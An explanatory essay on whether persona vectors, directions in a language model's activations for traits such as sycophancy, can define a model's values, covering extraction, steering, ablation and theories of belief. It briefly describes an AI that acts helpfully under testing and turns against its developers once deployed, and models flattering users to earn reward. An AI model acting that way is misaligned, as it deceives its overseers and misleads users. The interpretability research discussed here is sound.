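# Can internal trait directions such as persona vectors define what a language model values?

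## How a trait is read from a language model and written into it

Persona vectors are directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as empathy, malice or sycophancy. Researchers compute them by comparing the model's activity when it shows a trait with its activity when it does not. They use the vectors to measure how strongly a trait is present and to push the model towards or away from it. A trait here is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way. Sycophancy, for example, is the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. A value requires more than a tendency. It is a standard that the model uses to rank outcomes or actions as better or worse, and that guides its choices. Whether a direction could define what a model values, or only give evidence about it, depends first on what the direction is and how researchers obtain it.

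### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that every token passes through. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called the activation. We can picture the activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

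Each layer computes something from the activation it receives and adds the result back to that activation. The running total is called the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from input to output that the layers read from and write to along the way. Because the layers work by addition, a researcher can also add a vector to the stream, and the later layers will process it along with everything else.

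Information in these models also flows only forwards through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen compare a sentence about a bar that closes at four with one about a bar made of metal. The activation at "bar" cannot reflect which meaning is intended, because the words that settle it come later. The last token of a prompt is therefore the first whose activation can reflect the whole prompt, so it is a natural place to take a reading before the model answers.

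### Concepts as directions: a hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as directions in this space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a furriness direction. If an activation extends far along it, the model is representing its input as strongly involving fur. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives a more testable version, in which the distance along one fixed direction should rise steadily as the property becomes more present. A property for which the distance rose and then fell would be a counterexample.

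The hypothesis has considerable support, but *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, still lists it as an open question. It may also be more than one hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes several claims that go by the name, including that adding a concept shifts activations by a roughly constant offset, that a weighted sum of an activation's entries recovers the concept, and that each activation is a sum of many concept directions in varying amounts. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. A linear representation also need not be a single direction. The paper points to models that represent the days of the week and the months as circles, which take two dimensions. Researchers therefore have to check, for each trait, whether it has one good direction.

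### From a description to a vector

The persona-vector procedure starts with a researcher naming a trait and briefly describing it. A strong language model then turns the description into test material. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows the method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". It lists the test material as five pairs of opposed system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins), forty questions meant to elicit the trait, and a rubric for scoring the answers.

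In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) applied these steps to empathy and seven other traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For empathy, one prompt told the model to respond with deep understanding and reflect the person's emotional experience. An opposing prompt told it to stay detached, keep to the facts and treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. A typical question described a close friend who had just lost a job and asked how the model would support the friend.

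The model answered each of forty questions under each of ten prompts, and Karny and colleagues stored the activations for all 400 responses. Because a model told to be cold may not give a cold answer, a second language model, the judge, scored how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept responses to the empathetic prompts only if they scored above 50, and responses to the cold prompts only if they scored below 50. Other groups filter somewhat differently. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) discards refusals.

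The rest is arithmetic. For each remaining response, one averages the activations at a given layer over all the response's tokens, which leaves one list of numbers per response. One then averages these lists within each group and subtracts:

v = (1/n₊) Σ a⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ a⁻

Here v is the persona vector, a⁺ is the mean activation of a response that shows the trait, and n₊ is the number of such responses; a⁻ and n₋ are the same quantities for responses without the trait. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, so v contains all the systematic differences between them, including any that are not part of the trait.

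The formula gives a different vector at every layer, so researchers have to choose one. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual choice as the layer where the vector changes behaviour most. Karny and colleagues chose layer 20, where readings best tracked the amount of each trait requested in the prompt. These two criteria may pick different layers, so a model's empathy direction depends partly on what the researcher wants to use it for.

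### Projection, steering and ablation

To read a trait off the model, one takes an activation h from a new piece of text and measures how far it extends along v. This number is the projection:

projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The dot product h · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Karny and colleagues tested such readings with 25 artificial system prompts per trait, five for each of five requested strengths, and took the projection at the last token of each prompt. They measured how much of the variation in the readings the requested strength accounted for, using the statistic R², where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. They suspect that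 hallucination is hard to elicit and that its vector therefore rests on poor samples. They also found that shorter prompts gave larger readings than longer prompts with the same meaning, which makes it harder to treat a reading as a direct measure of the trait.

Steering writes to the model instead of reading from it. While the model runs, one adds a multiple of the vector to the activation:

h → h + αv

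A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) asked a model about eating only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when a sycophancy vector was added, but when the vector was subtracted it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat. The effect often changes gradually with α. Feng and colleagues report that a judge's score for "outgoing" rose from 23.2 at α = −1 to 45.4 without steering and 97.7 at α = 2. But "self-interested" rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 between α = 0 and α = 2, and Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degrade the text. Steering shows at least that the direction can influence behaviour, but it is harder to tell how much it shows about where the trait is located.

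Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction and leaves the rest as it was:

h → h − (h · v̂)v̂

The symbol v̂ stands for v divided by its length, which keeps only its orientation. After ablation the projection is exactly zero. If the trait then disappears from the model's answers, the model was in some way relying on that direction, though this too does not show that the trait resides there. Yao and colleagues point out a mismatch between the two interventions. In their 2024 work on how models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues computed one difference of means and used it for both addition and ablation, but its length affected only the addition. The two experiments count as evidence about a single refusal direction, yet strictly they concern different mathematical objects, a vector with a particular length and the line along which it lies.

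### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers. Two responses that show the trait have mean activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two that don't have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The first group averages (4, 1) and the second (1, 2), so the persona vector is the difference, v = (3, −1), with length √10, or about 3.16.

A new activation, h = (2, 2), has a dot product with v of 2·3 − 2·1 = 4. Dividing by the length of v, 3.16, gives a projection of 1.26. This number means little by itself, but the average activation with the trait projects to 3.48 and the average without it to 0.32, so the new activation is closer to the group without the trait.

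Steering with α = 0.5 adds (1.5, −0.5) and moves h to (3.5, 1.5), where the projection is 2.85. Ablation subtracts 0.4v, or (1.2, −0.4), and leaves (0.8, 2.4). The dot product of that point with v is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, as expected. Both operations also changed the second coordinate, because v has a nonzero second component. If that coordinate had encoded something unrelated to the trait, steering and ablation would have altered that too.

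### Probes and sparse-autoencoder features

A direction can also come from a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. Like a difference of means, a linear probe has one number per entry of the activation, but training picks those numbers to predict well rather than to record where the two groups lie. In the example above, a classifier trained to find the widest gap between the groups would use the direction (1, 0), because the first coordinate alone separates them, with the boundary at 2. The activation (2, 2) is on this probe's boundary, but the difference of means puts it on the side of the group without the trait.

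Yao and colleagues show that the two kinds of vector also behave differently when the coordinates change. If an axis is rescaled so that its values are ten times larger, a displacement along it becomes ten times larger too, but a probe's weight on it must become ten times smaller to keep the probe's output the same. The two are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of equal length.

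A sparse autoencoder finds features without being given a trait to look for. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers label the features afterwards, often with the help of another language model. Each feature has one vector for reading, which detects it in an activation, and another for writing, which the network adds when it rebuilds the activation.

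*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence of how much the choice of method matters in practice. It compared the methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma models. For detection, it measured how reliably a method ranked text with the concept above text without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For steering, a judge gave scores from 0 to 2 that combined the presence of the concept with fluency and how well the text followed the instruction.

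| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well, so a vector that detects a concept well may still steer poorly. The low scores for sparse autoencoders are in dispute, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose and labelled the features using human-tagged data and got steering close to that of a light form of retraining. Asking the model for the concept in a prompt still worked better, and in the tests by Wu and colleagues prompting scored 0.894, well above the probe, the difference of means and sparse autoencoders.

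### Where the method came from and what it is for

Lambert traces the idea to word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". In 2023 Turner and colleagues took the difference between a model's activations on a single pair of prompts and added it to later runs. Panickssery and colleagues found this too erratic and averaged over hundreds of pairs, each made of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters. Work on refusal and other behaviours followed in 2024, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues automated the process so that it needed only a description of the trait. Developers can use these vectors to flag an unwanted trait before the model answers, or to screen training data for examples likely to cause it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to 275 roles and 240 traits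 to track when a model drifts from its usual helpful-assistant persona and to keep its activations within a normal range. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used persona vectors for auditing and sorted 53 traits by whether a model shows them unprompted, shows them under steering or resists them.

Some researchers already treat the reading as more than evidence of a trait. Karny and colleagues asked eighty people to design a chatbot for emotional support and predict its traits, then compared the predictions with the projections. They concluded that the participants had misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits the researchers could analyse. This comparison treats the projection as the correct answer, but Karny and colleagues had validated it against what prompts asked for, not against what the chatbots then did. The participants were wrong if the projection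 is the trait itself, but if it is only a sign of the trait, some of the error may come from the measurement.

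## Whether a direction indicates, causes or defines a value

Karny and colleagues relied on a strong claim about what a direction is when they scored people's predictions against projections. Suppose a researcher finds a direction for sycophancy that seems to work well. This could mean that the projection tends to be high when the model flatters people (correlation), that activity along the direction helps to produce the flattery (causation), or that being sycophantic, for this model, consists in having activations that extend along the direction (definition). Each claim is stronger than the one before, and only the claim of definition would make the direction the ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score other tests.

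### What each claim needs as evidence

To show that a direction correlates with a trait, researchers need readings that track the trait in material they did not use to build the direction. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports a small test of this kind. It used questionnaire items to derive directions for the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists use to describe personality. The same directions cleanly separated adjectives for the positive end of each dimension from adjectives for the negative end.

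However, a model can process the word "anxious" without being anxious. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) built trait directions one at a time in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and found that the relations between them matched a structure derived from millions of human ratings. The researchers take this as evidence that the structure is latent in language, so any capable learner would pick it up from text. If so, a trait direction may encode what the model knows about personality in general rather than what the model is like. Conversely, Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even without having that concept.

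A causal claim needs evidence from an intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions. In their example, the first question is whether certain activations predict that a model will refuse a request. The second is whether changing those activations changes how often it refuses. The third is whether a change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. Evidence for an easier question does not settle a harder one. For example, activations might predict refusal perfectly only because an earlier layer encodes something else that affects both. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers on the inner workings of models and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed, which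 they blame more on the field's unsettled vocabulary than on its findings.

Steering is an intervention of this kind, and Joshi and colleagues call a direction found this way a "control handle". They want further evidence that the model itself uses the direction to represent the trait, such as effects that carry over to new kinds of prompt and combine as expected with the model's other computations.

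Even complete causal evidence would not establish a definition. If a direction were active whenever a model flatters someone, and removing it always stopped the flattery, the direction might be the trait, but it might also be a cause of the trait, or a step between the trait and the words. Shea (2012) makes this point about consciousness in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*. Experiments can show that two properties always occur together, but whether they are identical or merely linked by a law of nature is not a straightforwardly empirical matter. Anyone who proposes a definition therefore also has to explain why the inner state should count as the trait when the behaviour doesn't match it. The definition would also have to describe a role that different inner states can fill, because a direction at layer 20 of one model does not exist in a model with a different architecture.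 If sycophancy were that particular direction, no other model could be sycophantic.

### One trait, several values

Identifying a model's trait still leaves open what the model values, because different values can produce the same trait. Suppose a user shows three models a business plan with an obvious flaw, and all three praise it. The first values the user's approval above other outcomes. The second values kindness and tries to spare the user's feelings. The third praises the plan to get an easy reward, because agreement earned high ratings during training. All three show sycophancy, and a judge that reads only their answers may give them the same score.

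They would differ in other situations, such as when the user is about to put their savings into the business. The kind model should then warn the user, because praise would do harm. The model that values approval would keep praising the plan for as long as the user seemed to want praise. The model that values reward would do whatever it predicted raters would prefer. A vector averaged over ordinary cases of agreement does not distinguish between these models, because it contains only what tends to accompany agreement.

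A trait may also arise without any underlying value. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Continuing to whine at a clearly sceptical owner suggests a habit.

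Smith and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in Google's Gemma 3 27B. A prompt asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and told the model to reply with one letter. The model gave a wrong letter, which looks like deception to prevent harm. But it often went on to tell the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which a deceiver would hide. The researchers think it was more likely trying to find a compromise between refusing and following the instruction.

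Even a trait that sounds like a single value can cover several different ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) divides "evil" into four roots taken from the psychologist Roy Baumeister, including sadism and idealism. A model that recommends cruelty because it likes suffering and one that recommends it to serve a cause could get the same evil score even though they rank outcomes differently.

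Building a probe for a value is also harder than building one for a fact. Chalmers discusses a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to recover which squares held black or white tiles, and they could do this because they knew the state of the board and could check the probes against it. Chalmers says it is not obvious how to extend this method to goals without independent information about what the goals are. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, since "kill" and "humans" are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it.

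### The case for an inner ground truth

The argument for treating a direction as ground truth can be set out as follows:

1. The right answer about what a model values must not depend on what the model chooses to show.
2. The model's inner states produce its behaviour.
3. Researchers can measure those inner states.
4. Therefore, the measured inner state should decide whether the model has the value.

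One reason to require that a model's values be independent of what it shows is that a model can deceive. Smith and colleagues describe a system that recognises when it is being tested, acts helpfully until deployment and then acts against its developers. If its conduct during the test were the ground truth, the system would count as helpful by definition. This is a problem for defining values by test behaviour alone, but not for a definition that counts what the model would do in other situations, including those where it believed nobody was watching. Requiring this independence also means assuming that there is always a fact about what the model values. Smith and colleagues doubt the same assumption about beliefs. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Likewise, if a wish for approval and kindness would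 lead a model to act the same way in every situation, there may be no fact about which one it has.

Inner states produce a model's behaviour, because the model computes every word of its output from its activations. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that one kind of inner state lies behind each pattern of behaviour. Smith and colleagues give two cases where this fails. A model could be a giant table of stored answers, some of them deceptive, with nothing in the table to mark the deceptive ones. More realistically, a chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program need not contain anything that represents discovered attacks, because its search through possible moves can find each one separately. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that a regular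 habit need not have a single inner source.

The claim that researchers can measure the relevant state faces a more technical difficulty. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that later layers respond very little to some changes in the activation. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small changes in the activation on the output. If the later layers ignore a vector u, so that Ju = 0, then

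J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and v + u steers the model just as v does. Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect, at least for small changes.

This matters for reading a trait as well as for steering. In the two-dimensional example given earlier, the persona vector was (3, −1), and the activation (2, 2) projected closer to the group without the trait. Suppose the second coordinate has no effect on the later layers. The vector (3, 5) then steers the model in the same way. But along (3, 5), the activation (2, 2) projects to 2.74, which is closer to the average with the trait (2.92) than to the average without it (2.23). We can't determine from steering which reading is right. Taking the difference of means does pick out one vector, but that choice is based on the extraction method rather than on causal evidence.

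Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on five traits in a Llama and a Qwen model. They added random directions at right angles to each steering vector and compared the trait scores of the outputs. The scores differed on average by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by the common threshold of 0.2. But the outputs were not identical. Adding a perpendicular vector of matched length often substantially changed the model's scores for the next word. For formality in Qwen, these scores moved by 40.9, compared with 43.7 from steering itself. The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the algebra does, namely that trait scores cannot single out one direction. A closer look at the output might still tell some of the candidates apart.

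Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they don't establish that the measured state is the value. Drink-driving laws, for comparison, set a limit on blood alcohol, which impairs driving and which police can measure regardless of how sober the driver looks. But lawmakers chose the limit, and it doesn't perfectly separate good driving from bad. Researchers could similarly define "sycophancy" as a projection above some level, but choosing how to use the word would not show what the model values.

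### The circularity objection

The objection is that the direction gets its meaning from behaviour, because researchers compute it from responses they have already sorted by prompt or by a judge's score. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if enough of its opposed prompts led to responses at least 50 points apart on the judge's scale. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to estimate personality from activations, but still uses a judge to score outputs from 0 to 100. If these labels define the direction, it is hard to see how the direction could show that they are wrong.

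The causal evidence may be circular in the same way. Feng and colleagues checked their vectors by steering the model on held-out questions and scoring the results with another language model, GPT-4.1-mini. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* also used GPT-4.1-mini, both to extract its vectors and to evaluate them. Human raters agreed with the judge in about 91% of comparisons, but each comparison paired a response the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. Agreement on these easy cases is weak evidence of agreement on middling responses, where a judge and a direction are most likely to disagree.

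The circle does allow some correction. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of the responses in each group at random. Write m₊ for the true average activation with the trait and m₋ for the average without it. The measured difference is then

(0.9m₊ + 0.1m₋) − (0.1m₊ + 0.9m₋) = 0.8(m₊ − m₋)

This vector is shorter than the true one but points the same way, so it could classify some responses better than the judge that supplied the labels. Systematic errors do not cancel like this. If the judge mistakes warmth for flattery, and 10% of the group labelled sycophantic is in fact warm and honest, with average activation m_w, the difference becomes

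(0.9m₊ + 0.1m_w) − m₋ = 0.9(m₊ − m₋) + 0.1(m_w − m₋)

The second term tilts the vector towards warmth, so the vector will tend to be wrong in the same way as the judge. Their agreement will then look like confirmation.

### How water became H₂O

Shea gives the best reply to this objection, in answering a similar one about consciousness. Scientists identify conscious states largely through what people report, but Shea argues that a later test could still be more reliable than those reports. He compares this to water, which people first identified as a clear, odourless liquid that they could drink. Chemists then found that samples of it were H₂O, and by that standard ice is water too, although it fails the original test because it isn't liquid. The original test was good enough to start an inquiry that could later correct it. In the same way, a judge's labels might lead researchers to an inner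 state that they could then use to find errors in the labels.

For this to work, the samples must have one underlying cause. Jade is the standard example of a category that doesn't meet this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) notes that many people might take jade for a single kind of mineral, but the name covers two. If approval-seeking and kindness produce sycophantic answers through separate mechanisms, a direction averaged over both would mix two causes, just as an average over jade samples would mix two minerals. Some experiments on sycophancy, discussed later, suggest that it divides in roughly this way.

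The cause must also explain the cases researchers started with and predict new ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives the example of gold, whose atomic structure accounts for its colour and malleability. Anyone who identifies a metal as gold can also infer that it will dissolve in mercury. Similarly, a sycophancy direction would need to help explain why a model praises bad poems and why it drops a correct answer when a user objects, and to predict behaviour in situations that weren't used to extract it. The adjective test in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* is a modest success of this sort, though it concerns how the model handles words for traits rather than how it acts. A mean difference also falls short of the discovery of H₂O because it summarises the samples without explaining them.

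Shea also begins with several tests: whether people report what they see, use it to make choices, act on it and remember it. These signs usually agree, which suggests a common mechanism. Persona vectors often depend on one kind of label, a judge's reading of a response. The water case is disputed as well. In *The Chemistry of Substances and the Philosophy of Mass Terms*, van Brakel argues that sameness at the scale we can observe, rather than underlying structure, determines what a word like "water" refers to. If values are like that, finding the mechanism would explain why a model has a value without changing what it is to have one.

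### A thousand responses

Suppose a judge and a direction both look for sycophancy in 1,000 responses. Each flags 100, and they agree on 70 of those.

| | Direction flags it | Direction does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | 70 | 30 |
| **Judge does not flag it** | 30 | 870 |

The direction and the judge agree on 940 of the 1,000 responses, but two detectors that each flagged 100 responses at random would agree on about 820. In the other 60 cases, the direction flagged 30 responses that the judge did not, and the judge flagged 30 that the direction did not. These are the direction's errors if the judge's verdict defines sycophancy, and the judge's errors if the direction defines it, so the counts can't show which was wrong. Even the 70 responses that both flagged may not be sycophantic. If the direction was derived from the same judge's labels, both may be counting warmth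 as flattery.

A researcher could test the 60 cases where the direction and the judge disagree by asking each question again with the user holding the opposite opinion. Suppose the model switched sides in 25 of the 30 cases that only the direction had flagged, and in 5 of the 30 that only the judge had flagged. That would be good evidence that the direction had found real sycophancy the judge had missed, and that many of the judge's own flags were mistaken. But switching sides is also behaviour, so someone who defines sycophancy by behaviour could accept the result and say that the judge went wrong because it read only one answer to each question. The result would show that the direction was the better detector, but not whether sycophancy should be defined by the direction or by behaviour.

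## Behavioural and representational definitions of a value

Philosophers have long argued over whether to define a person's attitudes by behaviour or by inner states. Behavioural definitions equate having a value with being disposed to act and respond in certain ways, while representational definitions equate it with having an inner state that plays a certain role. Most of the arguments are about belief, but both sides expect them to apply to other attitudes, including valuing.

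### Valuing as a way of living

The fullest recent defence of the behavioural side is Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012). He holds that having an attitude mainly means matching a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people would regard as characteristic of that attitude. People who value their marriage will say so if asked, put time into working through tensions, accept some setbacks in their careers and feel alarm if their spouse's attitude seems to change. A disposition concerns what someone would do across a range of normal circumstances, including ones that never arise. Nobody has to match the whole stereotype, and some parts matter more than others.

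The dispositions include inner ones, so this is not crude behaviourism. Schwitzgebel counts what a person would feel and conclude as much as what they would do. Someone who treats their spouse well while privately hoping to leave matches only the outward part of the stereotype. He also rejects the view that people have whatever values they sincerely endorse, because it lets them take credit for ideals they don't live by. By the same reasoning, a language model's statement that it values honesty would be only a small part of what makes it honest.

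In the blog post *Superficialism about Belief* (2020), Schwitzgebel explains his position, "superficialism", with the example of an extravert, who enjoys parties, talks a lot and feels energised by meeting new people. There might be a big "E" written in some extraversion box in the extravert's mind, or the mechanism might be entirely different. Either way, the person is an extravert as long as they robustly act and react like one. A persona vector for extraversion would be like the "E" in the box. It might help to explain why a model is outgoing, but a model that was just as outgoing without it would be just as extraverted.

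The best argument for this view is Schwitzgebel's thought experiment about aliens from Beta Hydri. They trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan ways to get more of it, feel pleasure when they succeed and judge each other's trades accordingly. Most people would say that the aliens value molybdenum over gold, even without knowing anything about their biology. Schwitzgebel thinks this would be right even if the aliens turned out to be made of balsa wood. He argues that we talk about values in order to predict, praise and blame, so we should attribute them based on the patterns that matter for those purposes.

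The view also handles mixed cases easily. Schwitzgebel describes a professor who sincerely says that people of all races are equally beautiful but whose spontaneous reactions favour white people. He says she "kind of" finds them equally beautiful, and thinks that once her reactions are fully described, there is nothing more to find out. Language models may often be like this. A model might be strict about facts but flatter people about their poems. If researchers averaged its projections onto a sycophancy vector over many conversations, it could get the same middling score as a model that flatters everyone slightly, although the two have quite different dispositions.

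### What dispositions leave unexplained

The main objection is that dispositions don't explain enough. Schwitzgebel credits it to Eric Mandelbaum, who has made it repeatedly, including in a critique written with Jake Quilty-Dunn. If asked why an extravert enjoyed a party, a superficialist can only answer that she is an extravert and extraverts tend to enjoy parties. Someone who knows the mechanism can explain how the party affected her and how that led to enjoyment. Similarly, if a woman says that the capital of California is Chicago, a representationalist can explain that she stored this false sentence in memory and retrieved it when asked.

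In a card-sorting task, people told to make a pile of spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions pick out the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference by how people represent the task, since the second instruction contains negations that take extra work to process. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to sort more slowly, but this restates the result without explaining it.

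Schwitzgebel replies with an example from astronomy. Before Newton, some astronomers explained the motion of Mars by crystal spheres and others by magnetic chains or vortices. Those who only fitted the motion to a pattern explained less, but their accounts were more secure, because the proposed mechanisms were wrong. It would have been a mistake to define a planet as something carried by a vortex. He thinks theories of how the mind stores beliefs are at a similar stage.

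Researchers who study language models are in some ways better placed than those astronomers, because they can record every activation and change any weight. But they still need a theory of which parts matter. Many different vectors can steer a model in the same way, which suggests that trait directions are far from established mechanisms. *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), a later post by Schwitzgebel, cites the fact that the insides of deep-learning systems are almost uninterpretable as a reason to doubt simple stories about stored beliefs. In the discussion below the post, he concedes that if Mandelbaum's account of the mind's architecture were perfect, there would be stronger reasons to use "belief" for the inner state. His position therefore depends partly on an expectation about what science will find, and progress in understanding models could weaken it.

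### Values as inner representations

Representationalists hold that wanting something means having an inner representation of it that plays the right causal role. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out three conditions for such states, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The states must have content, so that they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied; they must have causal powers; and the ordinary generalisations about belief and desire must be largely true of them. A model that values honesty would then have an inner state that is about honesty, helps to produce honest answers and combines sensibly with the model's beliefs. For example, if the model believed that a draft contained a false claim, the state should make the model more likely to correct it.

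Theories differ on what gives a state its content. On informational theories, which Chalmers associates with Fred Dretske, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. On other theories, its content depends on its use, meaning what the state goes on to do. Projecting activations onto a direction provides evidence about what the direction correlates with, and steering provides evidence about its use. Chalmers notes that few philosophers now expect either principle to be enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. Honesty and kindness are closer to democracy than to the edges and colours that perception detects, so a good correlation is only weak evidence that a direction represents one of them.

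A definition based on directions also has to account for the difference between lasting attitudes and active ones. Chalmers points out that someone believes Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. He suggests that a neural network's lasting attitudes would be in its weights, which stay fixed between conversations, and its active ones in its activations. A projection measures only activations. A model that values honesty presumably still values it while converting cups to grams, when nothing about honesty is active, so the definition can't require a high projection at every moment. It could require that the projection would be high whenever honesty was at stake, but that would also define the value as a disposition, though an internal one.

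Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists face a dilemma. They could say that a system stores a representation whenever it has the dispositions of a believer, but then they agree with him in all but wording. Or they could commit to a particular design, but the more specific the design, the more likely it is to be wrong. Anyone who defines values by trait directions faces the same choice. Hardly anyone would deny that something in a sycophantic model's weights makes it sycophantic. The claim that sycophancy is a projection onto a trait direction above some threshold at layer 20 is much more specific, and one sycophantic model with a low projection would be a serious problem for it.

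### Interpretation and functional roles

Interpretationism, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett made influential, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes good sense as that of a rational agent who has them. It is close to dispositionalism, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the difference as partly one of emphasis. An interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together. If a model praises a flawed business plan, it may want to please the user, or it may have missed the flaw. To decide, the interpreter has to look at the model's other behaviour, such as whether it criticises the same plan when the user says a rival wrote it.

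One argument for interpretationism is that people already understand each other by attributing beliefs and desires that make sense of behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head. The usual objection is that too many things would then have beliefs and desires, since we can also make sense of a thermometer by attributing beliefs about the temperature to it. Dennett answers that attributing beliefs and desires to a system has to explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A chess computer passes this test. Schwitzgebel treats this as an important difference from his own view, which also takes conscious experience into account. Interpretationists must also accept that if two sets of values make equally good sense of everything a model would do, there is no further fact about which set the model has.

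Functional-role theories, a middle position, define a value as whatever state plays the right role. A wish for approval, for example, might be the state that becomes active in response to signs of a user's opinion and, together with beliefs about what the user wants to hear, produces praise. Different states could play this role in different systems, so aliens and language models could have values. But some state has to play it, so these theories keep the causal explanation that superficialism gives up. Trait directions fit most naturally into this kind of theory. A direction could turn out to play the role in a particular model, but the role would still define the value, and researchers would need an independent description of the role to recognise which direction plays it.

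Much then depends on where that description comes from. David Lewis proposed to collect common-sense platitudes about belief and desire and look for the states that make them true. This often gives the same results as dispositionalism. Other functionalists take the role from the scientific study of human minds, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that language models might then fail to count as having beliefs and desires merely because they work differently from people. Chalmers would avoid this by engineering broader concepts for AI, under which even a thermostat has a goal, such as a temperature of 70 degrees. This makes it easier to say that a model has goals, but less informative.

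### Applying the theories to language models

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test these theories on language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a memory and a planning procedure. Their main example is a set of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent recorded its observations as English sentences, and the language model picked out the important ones and planned the agent's day. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in the plan.

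According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, most of the theories imply that such an agent has beliefs and desires. It is disposed to act in ways that would bring about the party if its beliefs were true, and its behaviour is hard to explain unless it wants the party. It meets Fodor's conditions because its stored sentences have content and influence what it does. It also satisfies Lewis's version of functionalism, because the designers gave those sentences the roles that common sense gives to beliefs and desires. The main exception is Schwitzgebel's view, on which an agent without conscious experience would be a borderline case because it matches only part of the stereotype.

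This is a good argument that AI systems can have desires in several standard senses, but it gives little support to a definition based on activations, because the best candidates for the agent's desires, including its lasting wish to hold a party, are sentences in a file outside the neural network. The argument also doesn't show that a chatbot without such a file has lasting desires. Moreover, wanting a party falls short of having a standard for ranking outcomes. On Schwitzgebel's account this difference is small, because desiring something, valuing it and believing it good involve largely the same dispositions with different emphases.

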